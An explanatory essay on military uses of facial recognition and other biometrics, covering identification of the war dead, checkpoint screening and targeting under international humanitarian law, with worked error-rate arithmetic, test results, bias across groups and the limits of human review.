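# Identification Technology in War and the Limits of Humanitarian Justification

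## Background: who is identified in war, and why

Armed forces use biometrics, the automated recognition of a person from features such as the face, iris, fingerprints or gait, to identify people. Faces are easier to collect than fingerprints because a camera needs neither contact nor cooperation. A program turns the picture into a list of numbers called a face template and compares it with a stored set of templates called the gallery. In war, soldiers and officials use this kind of search mainly to name the dead, screen people at checkpoints, and confirm that a person in view is someone they intend to attack.

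One product can serve several of these purposes. According to Reuters' *Ukraine has started using Clearview AI's facial recognition during war* (2022), the US firm Clearview AI offered Ukraine its face search engine in March 2022, and its chief executive proposed using it to identify the dead, reunite refugees with their families and identify Russian operatives. An adviser to the firm also mentioned vetting people at checkpoints. Ukraine's defence ministry had already begun using the software, but the chief executive said it was unclear exactly what for.

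### One search, three uses

The technical steps are nearly the same for a corpse, a driver and a man seen from a drone. A device captures an image, software extracts a template and compares it with the gallery, and the system returns a score for how alike the faces are. Zwanenburg, a Dutch professor of military law, explains in the survey *Know Thy Enemy* (2021) that the result is a score because two samples from one person never agree exactly, since conditions, sensors and bodies vary. Somebody therefore has to decide how high a score counts as a match. A search also finds only people whose images are already in the gallery. A match supplies a name but not the person's legal status. Whether he is a civilian or a fighter has to be established from other information, such as intelligence that he commands an armed group.

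The condition of the person being identified varies widely. The dead cannot object or answer questions, and their faces decay. Lily Hamourtziadou and Welmoet Wels, in Articles of War's *Military Use of Biometrics Series* (2025), write that progressive distortion starts around 48 hours after death. A traveller at a checkpoint can show papers and dispute the result, if the soldiers will listen. Someone an analyst is watching from a distance usually does not know that a search is under way.

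Each use also needs a different gallery. A force identifying enemy dead wants the widest possible collection of photographs, because it seldom has the other side's personnel files. A checkpoint can work with a short watchlist or a register of local residents. Targeting needs images of particular people whom the force already regards as lawful targets, so in practice it must have enrolled them (recorded their biometrics) earlier. Zwanenburg concluded in 2021 that this requirement restricted biometric targeting to limited cases and a small number of armed forces.

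The result of the search then goes to different people. A dead soldier's name should go through official channels to his own side and then to his family. At a checkpoint, the result goes to a soldier who has to act on it within moments, and in targeting it goes to analysts and a commander. These uses can overlap. After Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, died in a US raid in October 2019, analysts identified his remains to confirm that the raid had succeeded, matching their DNA with a sample that his captors had taken at a detention centre in 2004.

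Identification errors do the least harm, though it can still be serious, when the subject is already dead. A false match may lead a family to believe wrongly that their son has died, and a missed match leaves a body without a name, but investigators can still compare documents, tattoos or DNA and correct the record. At a checkpoint, a false match can put an innocent person in detention, and a missed one can let an attacker through. In targeting, a false match can kill someone, which no later check can undo. An error rate that is acceptable to a forensic team may therefore be far too high for a commander, even if both use the same software.

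### From the uniform to the name

Between uniformed armies, a soldier's name hardly matters at the moment of attack. Issacharoff and Pildes (2013), in *Targeted Warfare*, describe the traditional model, in which uniforms and openly carried weapons identified the enemy. Soldiers could be attacked because they belonged to the opposing army, whether they had fired a shot, planted a bomb or only done clerical work. Membership also governed captivity, and armies released their prisoners collectively at the end of the war or in agreed exchanges. Blum (2010), in *The Dispensable Lives of Soldiers*, objects to this model and calls for further limits on killing enemy soldiers, but membership remains the legal test. A soldier's name becomes important after capture or death, when someone at home needs to know what happened.

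When the enemy wore a uniform, a fighter's individual identity was almost irrelevant. Few fighters without uniforms join an organisation in any formal or visible way, so their membership is hard to prove, and Issacharoff and Pildes argue that armies instead rely on what each person has done. A commander must then establish that this is the specific person believed to have committed those acts. The decision to detain or kill starts to resemble a judgment in a criminal case, and its fairness depends largely on identifying the right person.

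Zwanenburg gives the example of an American platoon in the Afghan village of Sarenzai, which in the summer of 2012 stopped a man it did not recognise and scanned his fingerprints with a portable device. The device matched him to the second most wanted Taliban figure in the south of the country, though nothing in his appearance had given him away. Voelz (2015), a US Army intelligence officer, describes in *The Rise of Iwar* how American forces reorganised over a decade to identify such enemies by biographical, biometric and forensic data instead of by uniform. By late 2014, he reports, the United States had carried out 500 targeted strikes away from conventional battlefields, killing some 3,600 people. Welsh (2019) calls the wider trend the individualisation of war, and writes that the same technical developments allow states to single out particular people for either attack or protection.

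An occupying army has even more reason to identify people because it stays. It has to police and administer a population in which a few people may want to attack it, and it can enrol people because it controls the roads everyone uses. The introduction to the same Articles of War series cites reports that Israel's extensive use of face recognition in Gaza has turned checkpoints into places of involuntary biometric collection.

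Militaries also want to identify individuals in conflicts other than insurgencies. US defence officials quoted in AFCEA's *Shift from War on Terror to Great Power Competition Moves Biometric Goals* (2021) expected biometrics to help against rival states that use proxies or unmarked troops, such as the "little green men" whom Russia sent into Ukraine. One official said that if 99 per cent of a city of 20 million supported an army, the other 1 per cent would still be 200,000 potential adversaries. He also described goggles, then in testing, that would check the faces in a crowd against a watchlist and draw a red box around a match.

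### Who takes part

Armed forces run most of these searches. The US military was still the principal user when Zwanenburg wrote, and NATO had announced its own biometric identification system in 2020. Armed forces also exchange data with police and intelligence services. International forces in Afghanistan passed biometric evidence to Afghan authorities for use in criminal trials. Voelz notes that the American effort eroded many of the distinctions between military operations, foreign intelligence and domestic security.

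Software firms provide the programs and sometimes the gallery. Many built their business on civilian or police customers, and they can attach conditions to military use. Clearview, for example, required its Ukrainian users to enter a case number and a reason before each search. Aid agencies take part less willingly. They register people to distribute food, cash or shelter, so they may hold personal details of the population an army wants to screen.

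States have given the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) tasks by treaty. According to the ICRC's *What is IHL?* (2017), these include visiting prisoners of war and restoring contact between relatives separated by conflict. Its Central Tracing Agency receives information on people in enemy hands and helps prevent them from going missing. Families wait for this news, and they often have photographs or know of scars or tattoos that can confirm or rule out a match.

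### The law of war in outline

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of war, exists to reduce the harm that war does. The ICRC defines it as law that protects people who are not, or are no longer, taking part in the fighting, and that restricts weapons and tactics. It binds every side once a conflict has started. A separate body of law, chiefly the UN Charter, governs whether a state may resort to force. The main sources of IHL are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, their Additional Protocols, and customary rules, which bind states through their general practice. The Conventions and the two Protocols of 1977 are older than military biometrics, so lawyers have to interpret how they apply to face recognition.

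Among the rules that govern fighting, Henckaerts's *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law* puts distinction first. The parties must always distinguish between civilians and combatants and may direct attacks only against combatants. In a war between states, combatants are all members of the armed forces except medical and religious personnel, and everyone outside the armed forces is a civilian. An enemy may attack a combatant because of that status alone, but not once he has surrendered, fallen into enemy hands or become defenceless through wounds. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Combatants must distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack or lose the right to be prisoners of war. The customary definition of a combatant covers only conflicts between states, and in wars against armed groups lawyers disagree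 about which members a soldier may attack, and when.

Another group of rules protects people in the power of a party to the conflict. Soldiers who fall into enemy hands become prisoners of war. *In the hands of belligerents* (Mahnad, 2022), an overview by an ICRC legal adviser, explains that they need give only their name, rank and serial number, that their captors may hold them until active hostilities end, and that states must set up information bureaux to report the prisoners' identities. The Third Geneva Convention also requires prisoners to give their date of birth.

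Foreign civilians have their own status, that of protected person. Article 4 of the Fourth Geneva Convention gives it to anyone in the hands of a party to the conflict, or of an occupying power, of which they are not a national, with exceptions for citizens of some neutral and allied states. Because an occupying power controls another state's territory, most of the inhabitants qualify. The occupier may take security measures against them if the war makes these necessary. The most severe are internment and assigned residence, which Mahnad stresses must be exceptional, temporary and non-punitive. People who fall outside every category still have basic guarantees, including a fair trial and protection from torture.

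Most of these rules are a compromise between military necessity, which permits the force a side needs to defeat its enemy, and humanity, which forbids suffering beyond that need. For example, an attack may cause incidental civilian deaths, but not if the expected harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Each party must search for and collect the dead "whenever circumstances permit", which gives a commander under fire some discretion.

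Human rights law continues to apply alongside IHL. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guides to IHL, notes that states can limit some human rights protections during armed conflict, and that the rule offering the most protection should generally apply. Human rights law is important for biometrics because IHL offers little protection for privacy. Zwanenburg finds that lawyers do not seem to read the Fourth Convention's guarantee of "respect for their persons" as limiting enrolment on privacy grounds.

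### The humanitarian justification and function creep

Face search is a dual-use technology, since it can serve military or coercive ends as well as civilian or humanitarian ones. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, cite Clearview's software as a civilian product that came to be used in conflict. They argue that developers bear some responsibility for any use they could reasonably have foreseen, even if they did not intend it, but may reduce that responsibility by taking steps to prevent such use.

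The humanitarian justification defends a tool by its benefit to the victims of war. Its strongest form starts from an existing duty. Parties to a conflict must record any particulars that may help to identify the enemy dead in their hands, so a state with a fast way of doing this has little excuse for burying people without names. Hamourtziadou and Wels argue in Articles of War that states able to identify the dead biometrically should do so, and that such methods may become the new standard of diligence. Jan-Phillip Graf and Jannik Neumann go nearly as far in Völkerrechtsblog's *Between Accuracy and Dignity* (2022), writing that one could argue states must use face recognition where feasible, as a supplement to other evidence because it produces false matches. Identification tells relatives what happened and gives investigators evidence about unlawful killings, and both have few alternatives.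 Refusing the tool harms the families who go on waiting for news.

Defenders can extend the argument to living people. A soldier who can confirm that a driver is not the wanted man may let him through, and a commander who checks a target's identity may call off an attack on the wrong person.

The opposing worry is function creep, the use of data or a tool for purposes beyond the one people accepted. This can happen without bad faith, because an army that already has the gallery, the devices and the trained operators needs little extra effort to put them to a further use. The people who agreed to the original purpose may never get a say in the next one. Data can also fall into other hands. In August 2021, reports emerged that the Taliban had obtained American biometric devices. *Biometrics and International Humanitarian Law* (Zwanenburg, 2021) records the resulting fears that the Taliban would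 use them to find and punish Afghans who had worked with international forces.

Albert Fox Cahn, who directed the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group in New York, told Reuters that identifying the dead was probably the least dangerous use of face recognition in war. He objected that once the systems and their databases reach the battlefield, "you have no control over how it will be used and misused."

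## How face matching works and how often it errs

How often a face search goes wrong depends on the software, the picture, the length of the list and the setting the operator chooses. A program that is nearly perfect in a laboratory can be unreliable on a road at dusk.

### From a picture to a list of candidates

The program first has to find a face in the photograph or video frame. Rosenzweig and Pacholska (2025), in *The use of facial recognition for targeting under international law*, compare this step with the feature that lets a camera focus on faces. Detection shows that a face is present but does not identify the person. It can fail if the person looks down, turns away or covers their face, and then the search never starts.

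The program then computes the template. Modern systems use a neural network, which developers train on many photographs until pictures of one person produce similar numbers and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The individual numbers do not correspond to visible features such as the width of a nose. If blur or shadow hides too much of the face, the program may fail to produce a template.

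Next, the program compares the new template with those in the gallery and gives each pair a similarity score. Developers use their own scales, so a score means little outside the product that produced it. Essex Police, in south-east England, said it would run its live cameras at a threshold of "0.6 or above" to keep false alarms even across groups. A campaign group pointed out that this figure came from tests of NEC's software, while the force was using Corsight's, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*.

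The operator usually controls two settings, the threshold and the number of candidates to return. With the threshold at zero, the program always returns the closest faces it has, even if the person is not in the gallery. The US standards institute, NIST (2021), calls this mode investigation. With a threshold above zero, the program may return nothing, which is the correct result when the person is not in the gallery.

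A person then reviews the candidates. In British police searches, more than one officer typically reviews them, and the list may run to dozens of faces. A forensic team with an unidentified body can work in the same way. A soldier at a checkpoint cannot study 50 photographs for every driver, so he needs a threshold strict enough that most searches return no candidates.

### Verification, identification and the threshold

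Verification compares a face with one stored template, as when a phone checks its owner's face, while identification compares it with every template in a gallery. Rosenzweig and Pacholska, who call verification "authentication", expect armies to use it to confirm a known combatant's identity before a targeted killing. They expect identification to be more useful against civilians who take a direct part in hostilities.

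The difference between one-to-one and one-to-many matching narrows in the field. A drone looking for one man compares every face it sees with his. If it scans 1,000 people before it finds him, it has about as many chances to pick the wrong person as a checkpoint that searches one driver against a list of 1,000.

In both cases the threshold determines which mistakes the system makes. Two photographs of the same man can get a low score, and photographs of two different men sometimes get a high one because the men look alike. The two ranges of scores overlap, so no threshold can separate all the true matches from all the false ones. Raising the threshold rejects more lookalikes but also more true matches.

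The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) shows the size of this effect. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the program that British police use to search custody photographs, which is made by the German company Cognitec. It photographed 401 volunteers, most of them actors and extras, and searched for them among about 180,000 images. With no threshold, the program ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. With a threshold of 0.9, it returned no false matches in 3,914 searches for people who were not in the gallery, but it found only 91.9 per cent of those who were. In about 8 per cent of searches for people in the gallery, the program ranked the right face first but discarded it because its score was below the threshold.

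A low threshold produces more false matches. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of the US Congress through Amazon's face recognition service, which wrongly matched 28 of them with police mugshots. Amazon replied that the testers had used a threshold of 80 per cent, while it recommended 95 per cent for police work. Rosenzweig and Pacholska, who recount the episode, know of no public information on the thresholds that armed forces use in battle.

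They also describe a high threshold as a demand for, say, 99 per cent certainty, which is easy to misread. A similarity score measures how alike two pictures are. The chance that the match is correct also depends on other things, above all how many people the program searched and whether the right person was among them.

### How errors grow with the gallery

Suppose that a program wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. That is its false match rate, f. Someone who is not in the gallery gets through one comparison without a false match with probability 1 − f, and through all N comparisons with probability (1 − f)^N. The false alarm rate, which is the chance of at least one false match, is therefore:

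1 − (1 − f)^N

If the false match rate f is one in a million, the false alarm rate is about 0.1 per cent for a gallery of 1,000 people, 1 per cent for 10,000 and 86 per cent for 2 million. While the false alarm rate is small, it is close to N times f, so doubling the gallery roughly doubles it. At 2 million, a search for someone not in the gallery returns two wrong people on average. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Britain's Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photographs. At the same false match rate, each search of it would return about 19 wrong photographs on average.

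Operators of large galleries therefore raise the threshold. To bring the false alarm rate for a gallery of 2 million people back down to 0.1 per cent, they need a false match rate of about one in 2 billion. The higher threshold also makes the system miss more true matches.

The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, but they are not quite, because every comparison in a search uses the same new picture. A blurred or very ordinary face may resemble many people in the gallery, while a distinctive one may resemble nobody. For a given average f, fewer searches therefore go wrong than the formula predicts, but the errors keep falling on the same people. For example, a man who resembles someone on the list may set off the alarm every time he drives to work.

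A bigger problem is that f may be wrong for the place where the system is used. Developers can measure it on random pairs of people, most of whom look nothing alike. When soldiers compare young men from one district with a list of other young men from the same district, more of the pairs look alike, and some are brothers. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) notes that twins and lookalikes can increase false alarms.

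A published error rate may also refer to either one comparison or a whole search. Negri, Hupont and Gomez (2024), in *Face Recognition*, put the accuracy of the best systems in crowded places above 95 per cent at a false acceptance rate of one in 10,000. A false acceptance rate usually refers to a single comparison. If it does here, checking passers-by against a watchlist of 1,000 people would raise a false alarm for nearly one innocent person in ten.

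### Few targets among many travellers

If 10,000 people pass through a checkpoint in a day and 20 of them are on the watchlist, a system that misses 10 per cent of listed people will correctly raise 18 alerts. The other 9,980 travellers will set off about 10 false alerts at a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, or about 100 at 1 per cent. By the formula above, those rates correspond to watchlists of 1,000 and 10,000 names.

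| Listed people among 10,000 travellers | False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| 20 | 1% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 2 | 0.1% | about 2 | 10 | 15% |
| 2 | 1% | about 2 | 100 | 2% |

In the second row, an alert is only about 15 per cent likely to be right, even though the system gives a false alarm for just one innocent person in a hundred, because innocent travellers outnumber wanted ones by about 500 to one. A soldier who hears the false alarm rate may conclude that an alert is 99 per cent likely to be right. With the same equipment, alerts become less reliable as wanted people become rarer, so they are least reliable in a quiet district where hardly anyone on the list ever passes.

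Adding names freely also leads soldiers to stop more innocent people. If an army adds 9,000 minor suspects to a list of 1,000, and none of them ever comes through this checkpoint, the soldiers there stop 90 more innocent people a day without catching anyone extra.

The error that harms civilians is different when the gallery is a register of everyone allowed to pass. If soldiers turn back anybody the system fails to recognise, a miss strands a resident, while a false match lets an outsider through. Raising the match threshold would protect civilians at a watchlist checkpoint but strand more of them at this one. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) examined a similar arrangement at airports, where one-to-many search is used for travellers in transit.

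Even software that made no mistakes would reduce privacy, since it has to process all 10,000 faces to find 20. Negri and colleagues propose weighing that loss, which they tie to the number of people passing and the type of place, against the harm the wanted person could do. Their framework is for police in peacetime, but an officer deciding where to put a checkpoint faces a similar choice.

### What tests have found

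NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs the best-known tests of these programs. Developers submit their software in sealed form and NIST runs it on its own images, so the results do not depend on what vendors choose to reveal. In the newest round with published claims, from August 2026, the French supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in most of the one-to-many tests, including a search of 12 million people using police mugshots. It said its errors on border photographs had fallen by more than 40 per cent since its 2025 entry, but it gave no error rates. Six months earlier, Biometric Update's *STCon edges in among established facial recognition accuracy leaders in NIST 1:N* had reported that a program from QazSmartVision, submitted at the end of 2024, still had the lowest miss rate in several categories.

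With good portraits, the best programs submitted to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* in November 2018 failed to rank the right person first in about 0.1 per cent of searches of a database of 12 million people. ID Tech Wire reported that by July 2024 leading developers' programs were missing 0.10 to 0.15 per cent of people while limiting false alarms to one search in 1,000, which is a harder condition. Citing NIST's February 2024 edition, Rosenzweig and Pacholska give a success rate above 99 per cent in ideal conditions, and an error rate that can reach 20 per cent or more when someone is moving or the background is unclear. Later programs have improved on those numbers, but the gap between good and bad images is likely to matter more to an army than further gains by the best programs.

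NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes the very low error rates to the use of mugshots, which are taken with a cooperative subject and an official supervising the camera, and says that accuracy is lower for other images. In its 2018 tests, NIST traced most of the remaining misses to ageing, facial injury and poor pictures. For at least 5 per cent of images, the right match scored too weakly for the program to tell it from a wrong one, so a person had to decide. Injured faces and old photographs are common in war, and the faces of the dead also decompose.

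A British street test is a closer parallel to a checkpoint. For its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory replayed video of volunteers walking past police cameras in central London, up to ten times each, among the ordinary crowd. At a threshold of 55 (Corsight's scale differs from Cognitec's), the software found 89 per cent of the volunteers on the watchlist. It raised a false alert for about one person in 5,700 with a list of 18,000 images, and one in 57,000 with a list of 1,800. Both figures imply a false match rate near one in 100 million. At the imaginary checkpoint, with the longer list, this software would give 18 true alerts and about two false ones.

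That is far better than the worked example, and it weakens any claim that live face recognition must give soldiers more false alarms than they can handle. But the tests took place on bright, sunny days in July 2022, with high-quality reference pictures that the researchers took for the study. They told the volunteers to walk normally and not to look down at their phones. Even so, the share found ranged from 84 per cent to 93 per cent depending on location and date. The laboratory estimated the false alert figures by scaling down results from a list of 180,000, against which only three volunteers set off a false alert. With so few errors, the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

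Field use of the same product shows how rare the targets are. ID Tech Wire's *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation* (2026) gives totals for 22 deployments. Cameras screened more than 353,000 faces and raised 173 alerts, about one for every 2,000 people. Officers stopped or approached people 143 times and made 57 arrests. Evaluators reported no false positives, but they could not count misses because nobody knows how many people on the list walked past without an alert. To measure misses, the laboratory had to use volunteers whose identities it knew.

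### Differences between groups

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups of people. To find them, researchers vary one characteristic at a time, as NIST did for race, sex and age with police mugshots in its *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2019). IDEMIA said it ranked in the top tier in the 2026 round for how evenly its false alarms fall across groups, again without giving rates.

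In the British test of the Cognitec program, with the threshold at 0.8, searches for people who were not in the gallery returned a false match for 0.04 per cent of white subjects, 4.0 per cent of Asian subjects and 5.5 per cent of black subjects. The rate was 9.9 per cent for black women and 0.4 per cent for black men. It was 5.2 per cent for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1 per cent for those over 41, so the software made more mistakes about people of the age at which most soldiers fight. The groups were small, with 60 black women among the 401 volunteers, but the differences were statistically significant.

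At a threshold of 0.9, the program made no false matches in any group, but it missed some groups more often than others. It found 98 per cent of Asian subjects, 91 per cent of white subjects and 87 per cent of black subjects. The stricter setting had removed the bias in false matches but exposed one in misses, which has a less serious effect on innocent people.

Users may not welcome the stricter setting. Wilding and Boffey report that British police forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. An intelligence unit that commanders judge by the number of names it produces would feel the same temptation, and its wrong names would have worse consequences.

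The tested version of the Cognitec software was also old. The company told Biometric Update (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*) that several later upgrades had made matching more accurate and greatly reduced bias. That may well be true, but the example still applies to any army that buys a system and does not update it.

The Corsight results were more even. At threshold 55, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups, either in false alerts or in the share of listed people found. However, there were only three false alerts, too few to reveal a difference. When the laboratory loosened the threshold to 50, the differences in false alerts became significant. With a list of 18,000, the false alert rate for the worst-affected group passed one in 1,000, the ceiling that British police guidance suggests for most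 operations. The software found 94 per cent of listed black men and 86 per cent of listed white men, the reverse of the gap critics usually fear. Essex Police (2026) notes that a separate Cambridge study found the advantage in identifying black men statistically significant, while the laboratory did not.

False matches harm different people depending on how the system is used. In a retrospective search, the National Physical Laboratory points out, a false match affects someone in the gallery, who may become a suspect, and not the unknown person in the picture. It also affects someone in the gallery when investigators try to identify a dead soldier. At a checkpoint, it affects the person in front of the camera.

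An army abroad needs to know how well the software works on the local population. If the false match rate for local people is ten times the developer's average, a watchlist of 1,000 will produce about as many false matches as a list of 10,000 would at the average rate, and soldiers cannot tell this from the screen. Travellers are also more likely to be falsely matched if the list is drawn mostly from their own ethnic group, because it contains more possible lookalikes.

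### Disabled people and the "normal" body

Testers usually record race, sex and age. Anna Rosalie Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Body Does Not Lie, or Does It?* that biometric systems rest on a wider assumption about what a normal body looks like and how it behaves. Designers angle face cameras for people of typical height, build hand scanners for palms of a certain size, and expect clear speech from anyone using a voice system. They also train the software on data that mostly leaves out unusual bodies.

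A disabled person may therefore be unable to enrol, for instance because a prosthetic limb leaves no fingerprint, or may get only a low-confidence match, as could happen with a facial deformity. A soldier may treat an ambiguous reading as a sign of hostility. Greipl gives the example of an autistic civilian misread by software that interprets behaviour rather than matching faces, but a soldier could react the same way to an uncertain face match. A person who cannot enrol may also miss out on aid or early warnings that depend on registration.

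Greipl reasons from how designers build these systems and gives no error rates for disabled people, so the size of the problem is unknown. NIST's finding that facial injuries account for some of the remaining misses supports Greipl's argument. War causes many such injuries, so the software will handle more people badly as the fighting goes on.

She wants developers to involve disabled people in the design from the start, record disability in their test data, and let a system use another feature, such as voice or gait, when the face is unreliable. She also suggests adapting the match threshold to the person. She does not discuss the fact that a lower threshold for someone with an unusual face would reduce misses but make false matches more likely for the people it is meant to help. Using a different feature avoids this problem but requires collecting more data from everybody. She recommends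 that soldiers practice with low-confidence readings, so that they learn to check further when they get one.

### Whether a person can catch the mistakes

Most proposals for safe use end with a human check, whose value depends on how well people compare faces. Rosenzweig and Pacholska put human performance at 97.53 per cent. They argue that if the images are good and the software performs better than that, there seems to be no need for an additional human check, especially when the timing of an attack is crucial.

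Their source is a 2017 trade article, Biometric Update's *Ping An Technology developing AI face recognition technology with record results*, which reported that a Chinese company had scored 99.60 per cent on a public benchmark called Labeled Faces in the Wild, compared with 97.53 per cent for the human eye. The human figure comes from *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (Kumar, Berg and colleagues, 2009). The researchers, at Columbia University, showed paid online workers 6,000 pairs of photographs from the benchmark and asked whether each pair showed the same person. They averaged ten answers for each pair.

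With the original photographs, the workers were right 99.20 per cent of the time. When the researchers blacked out almost everything except the face, accuracy fell to 97.53 per cent. When they hid only the face, accuracy was still 94.27 per cent, because the setting, such as a press conference or a sports ground, often revealed the answer.

The workers' task was unlike a soldier's because they faced no danger and judged still photographs, many of public figures they might already have known. Averaging ten opinions also reduces the effect of individual mistakes, so one person working alone would probably do worse. But the workers had no special training, and a skilled examiner with good pictures might do better. The figure could be too high or too low for a military analyst, and the experiment doesn't show which.

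The 97.53 per cent figure is also for verification, and comes from a benchmark in which half the pairs show the same person. A guard with that accuracy who compared 10,000 travellers with a single wanted photograph would wrongly stop about 250 of them, if his errors fell equally on matching and non-matching pairs. Random pairs are easier to judge than face search results, because the two people often differ visibly in age or sex. A reviewer of search results sees the person whom the software has picked as the closest match among thousands or millions. When the software is wrong, it tends to pick a lookalike, which is the hardest case for a human as well.

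If 97.53 per cent were the right standard, software would have passed it by 2017. But Rosenzweig and Pacholska accept that performance drops in the field, and they call a human in the loop probably the only safeguard available at present. They also raise a fair objection to relying on people: tired and frightened soldiers make more mistakes, while software does not tire. However, the conditions that wear soldiers out, such as darkness, dust and distance, also spoil the pictures the software depends on. To settle whether soldiers, software or the two together make the fewest errors, an army would have to test all three on the same field images, with few wanted people among many others.

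What matters is the combined error rate of the soldier and the program. Multiplying their separate error rates would give the right figure only if they made their mistakes independently, but both compare the same two pictures, and the soldier already knows that the program has found a match.

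## Identifying the dead

A forensic team has more time than a guard at a checkpoint and can use evidence other than photographs. The law required armies to collect such evidence decades before face recognition existed.

### The duty to record

In a war between states, the First Geneva Convention governs how an army treats the enemy soldiers it finds dead. Article 15 requires the army to search for them without delay whenever circumstances permit, particularly after an engagement, and to stop anyone from robbing the bodies. Article 16 requires it to record any particulars that may help identify each one. The article lists the soldier's country, service number, names and date of birth, anything else on his identity card or disc, the date and place of his death, and the cause. The list is open-ended, so an army may add photographs or fingerprints. Article 17 requires a careful examination of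 the body before burial, by a doctor if possible, to confirm the death and establish who the person was.

The same article restricts cremation, which destroys the evidence a later examiner would need. An army may cremate only for imperative reasons of hygiene or because of the dead person's religion. According to the ICRC's legal factsheet *Humanity After Life* (2025), the hygiene exception will seldom apply, because dead bodies usually do not spread disease.

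Rule 116 in the ICRC's study of customary law applies to civil wars and wars between states, and binds both governments and armed groups. Each party must record all available information before it disposes of a body, and must mark the grave. The ICRC calls identification an "obligation of means", which means that a party must do everything it can with the means it has, but does not break the law merely because a body remains unidentified.

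Article 32 of Additional Protocol I bases these duties on the right of families to know what happened to their relatives. Without a confirmed death, a family may be unable to settle the missing man's property, and his wife may be unable to remarry. IHL does not determine the legal status of a missing person, so relatives depend on whatever national law provides, such as a certificate of absence.

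### The official route for the news

Under the Geneva Conventions, news of a soldier's death reaches his family through governments. When a war breaks out, each state must set up a national information bureau to collect identity details about enemy soldiers in its hands, dead or alive. Military units, hospitals and morgues report to the bureau. It passes the details to the ICRC's Central Tracing Agency, which sends them to the country the soldier served, and that country informs the family. The bureau also forwards his belongings, including any will, and one half of his double identity disc.

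The ICRC Legal Division's *Note on the National Information Bureau* (2025) accepts modern methods at every step. A bureau may use the most advanced technology it has, and a state may take fingerprints or retinal scans from a prisoner who is too ill to give his name. It adds that the bureau must follow any data protection rules that apply to it, including the rule against collecting more data than the purpose requires.

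The route depends on the soldier's own government passing on the news. If that government prefers to hide its losses, a family may hear nothing even if the enemy has done everything the Convention requires. The Central Tracing Agency has no duty under the Conventions to contact families itself, although in practice it has done so.

In civil wars the parties need not set up a bureau, but they can agree to exchange the same information through a neutral body. In *Mitigating the risk of military personnel becoming unaccounted for on the battlefield* (Demeyere and Ojeda, 2025), Vaughn Rossouw, a legal adviser at the ICRC, warns that a state may refuse to recognise an armed group's identification of a body, and that the dispute can delay the death certificate a family needs to claim a pension. Rossouw advises armed groups to search for bodies, protect them, record the graves and let impartial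 organisations collect the remains.

### From recovery to a name

Stephen Fonseca, a former coroner who leads the ICRC's Military Personnel Identification Project, told Demeyere and Ojeda that identification starts at the scene rather than in a laboratory. The recovery team should record where the body lay and the person's vehicle and unit. Some teams send a drone to look first because the body may be booby-trapped.

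Investigators next examine the objects on the body. An identity card, a disc or a name on a uniform gives them a presumptive identity, which they still have to confirm because a soldier may be wearing somebody else's jacket. Bodies often have no disc. Fonseca has met soldiers who think that wearing one brings bad luck, and Rossouw has met some who think it looks feminine.

The examiner then turns to the body. The forensic case report *Secondary Identifiers as Critical Tools in Decomposition* gives the usual division into primary identifiers (fingerprints, teeth and DNA) and secondary identifiers (features such as tattoos and prostheses). The examiner must compare all of them with a record from the person's lifetime.

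Fingerprints are usually the quickest way to identify a body. Fonseca says that if a soldier's own army holds his prints, a team in the field can scan a dead finger, send the image home and possibly have a name within minutes. Teeth last longer than skin, but the examiner needs dental records or X-rays to compare them with. Mobile CT scanners can now image teeth and bones near the battlefield.

DNA can identify remains that no other method can, including bones that would have given no result ten or twenty years ago. It also works without a sample from the soldier, because a parent and child share half their DNA and a laboratory can compare the body with close relatives. The process takes from days to months. Water speeds up the damage to DNA from as early as 72 hours after death, and also separates the outer skin, which carries the fingerprints, from the body.

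Fonseca thinks armies now rely too much on DNA. Sending every body for DNA testing overwhelms laboratories and fills morgues, and he has seen it lead to missed and mistaken identifications. In many cases a fingerprint or a well-documented tattoo would have identified the body faster.

Relatives can also identify the dead by viewing the body or a photograph of it. This is generally reliable in routine autopsy work, where people view someone they know soon after death, but it can be very unreliable after disasters. *Application of the "bubbling" procedure to dead body portraits in forensic identification* refers to reported error rates of 50 per cent, but accepts that in some mass-death situations there may be no other practical option.

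There are limits to what an examiner may do to identify a body. Völkerrechtsblog notes that courts have treated it as a war crime to cut off a dead person's head or hands for identification. Photographing the face is much easier to reconcile with respect for the dead.

An enemy soldier's body is harder to identify because his fingerprint records, dental records and relatives are all in the other country. An army that finds the body can take a DNA sample the same day, but it has nothing to compare the sample with unless the other side cooperates. Both sides can access photographs on social media, however, which is the best practical reason for a face search.

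### A face as a lead

A face search produces candidate names that investigators can check. They can look for the dead man's tattoos in a candidate's holiday pictures, compare ages and units, and find relatives who might give a DNA sample. The search doesn't have to rank the right man first, as long as he is among the candidates and somebody checks them.

The closest thing to a test with real casualties relied on human comparison rather than software. Wilkinson, Pizzolato and colleagues (2024), in *Post-mortem to ante-mortem facial image comparison for deceased migrant identification*, studied 29 dead people whom forensic teams in Milan had already identified. A researcher with no previous experience of comparing faces followed a written protocol to try to match photographs of the bodies with photographs from life. The researcher kept the right person as a possible match for 27 of the 29 bodies,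 but also kept nine wrong candidates. If the researcher had named the best-supported candidate each time, three bodies would have received the wrong name.

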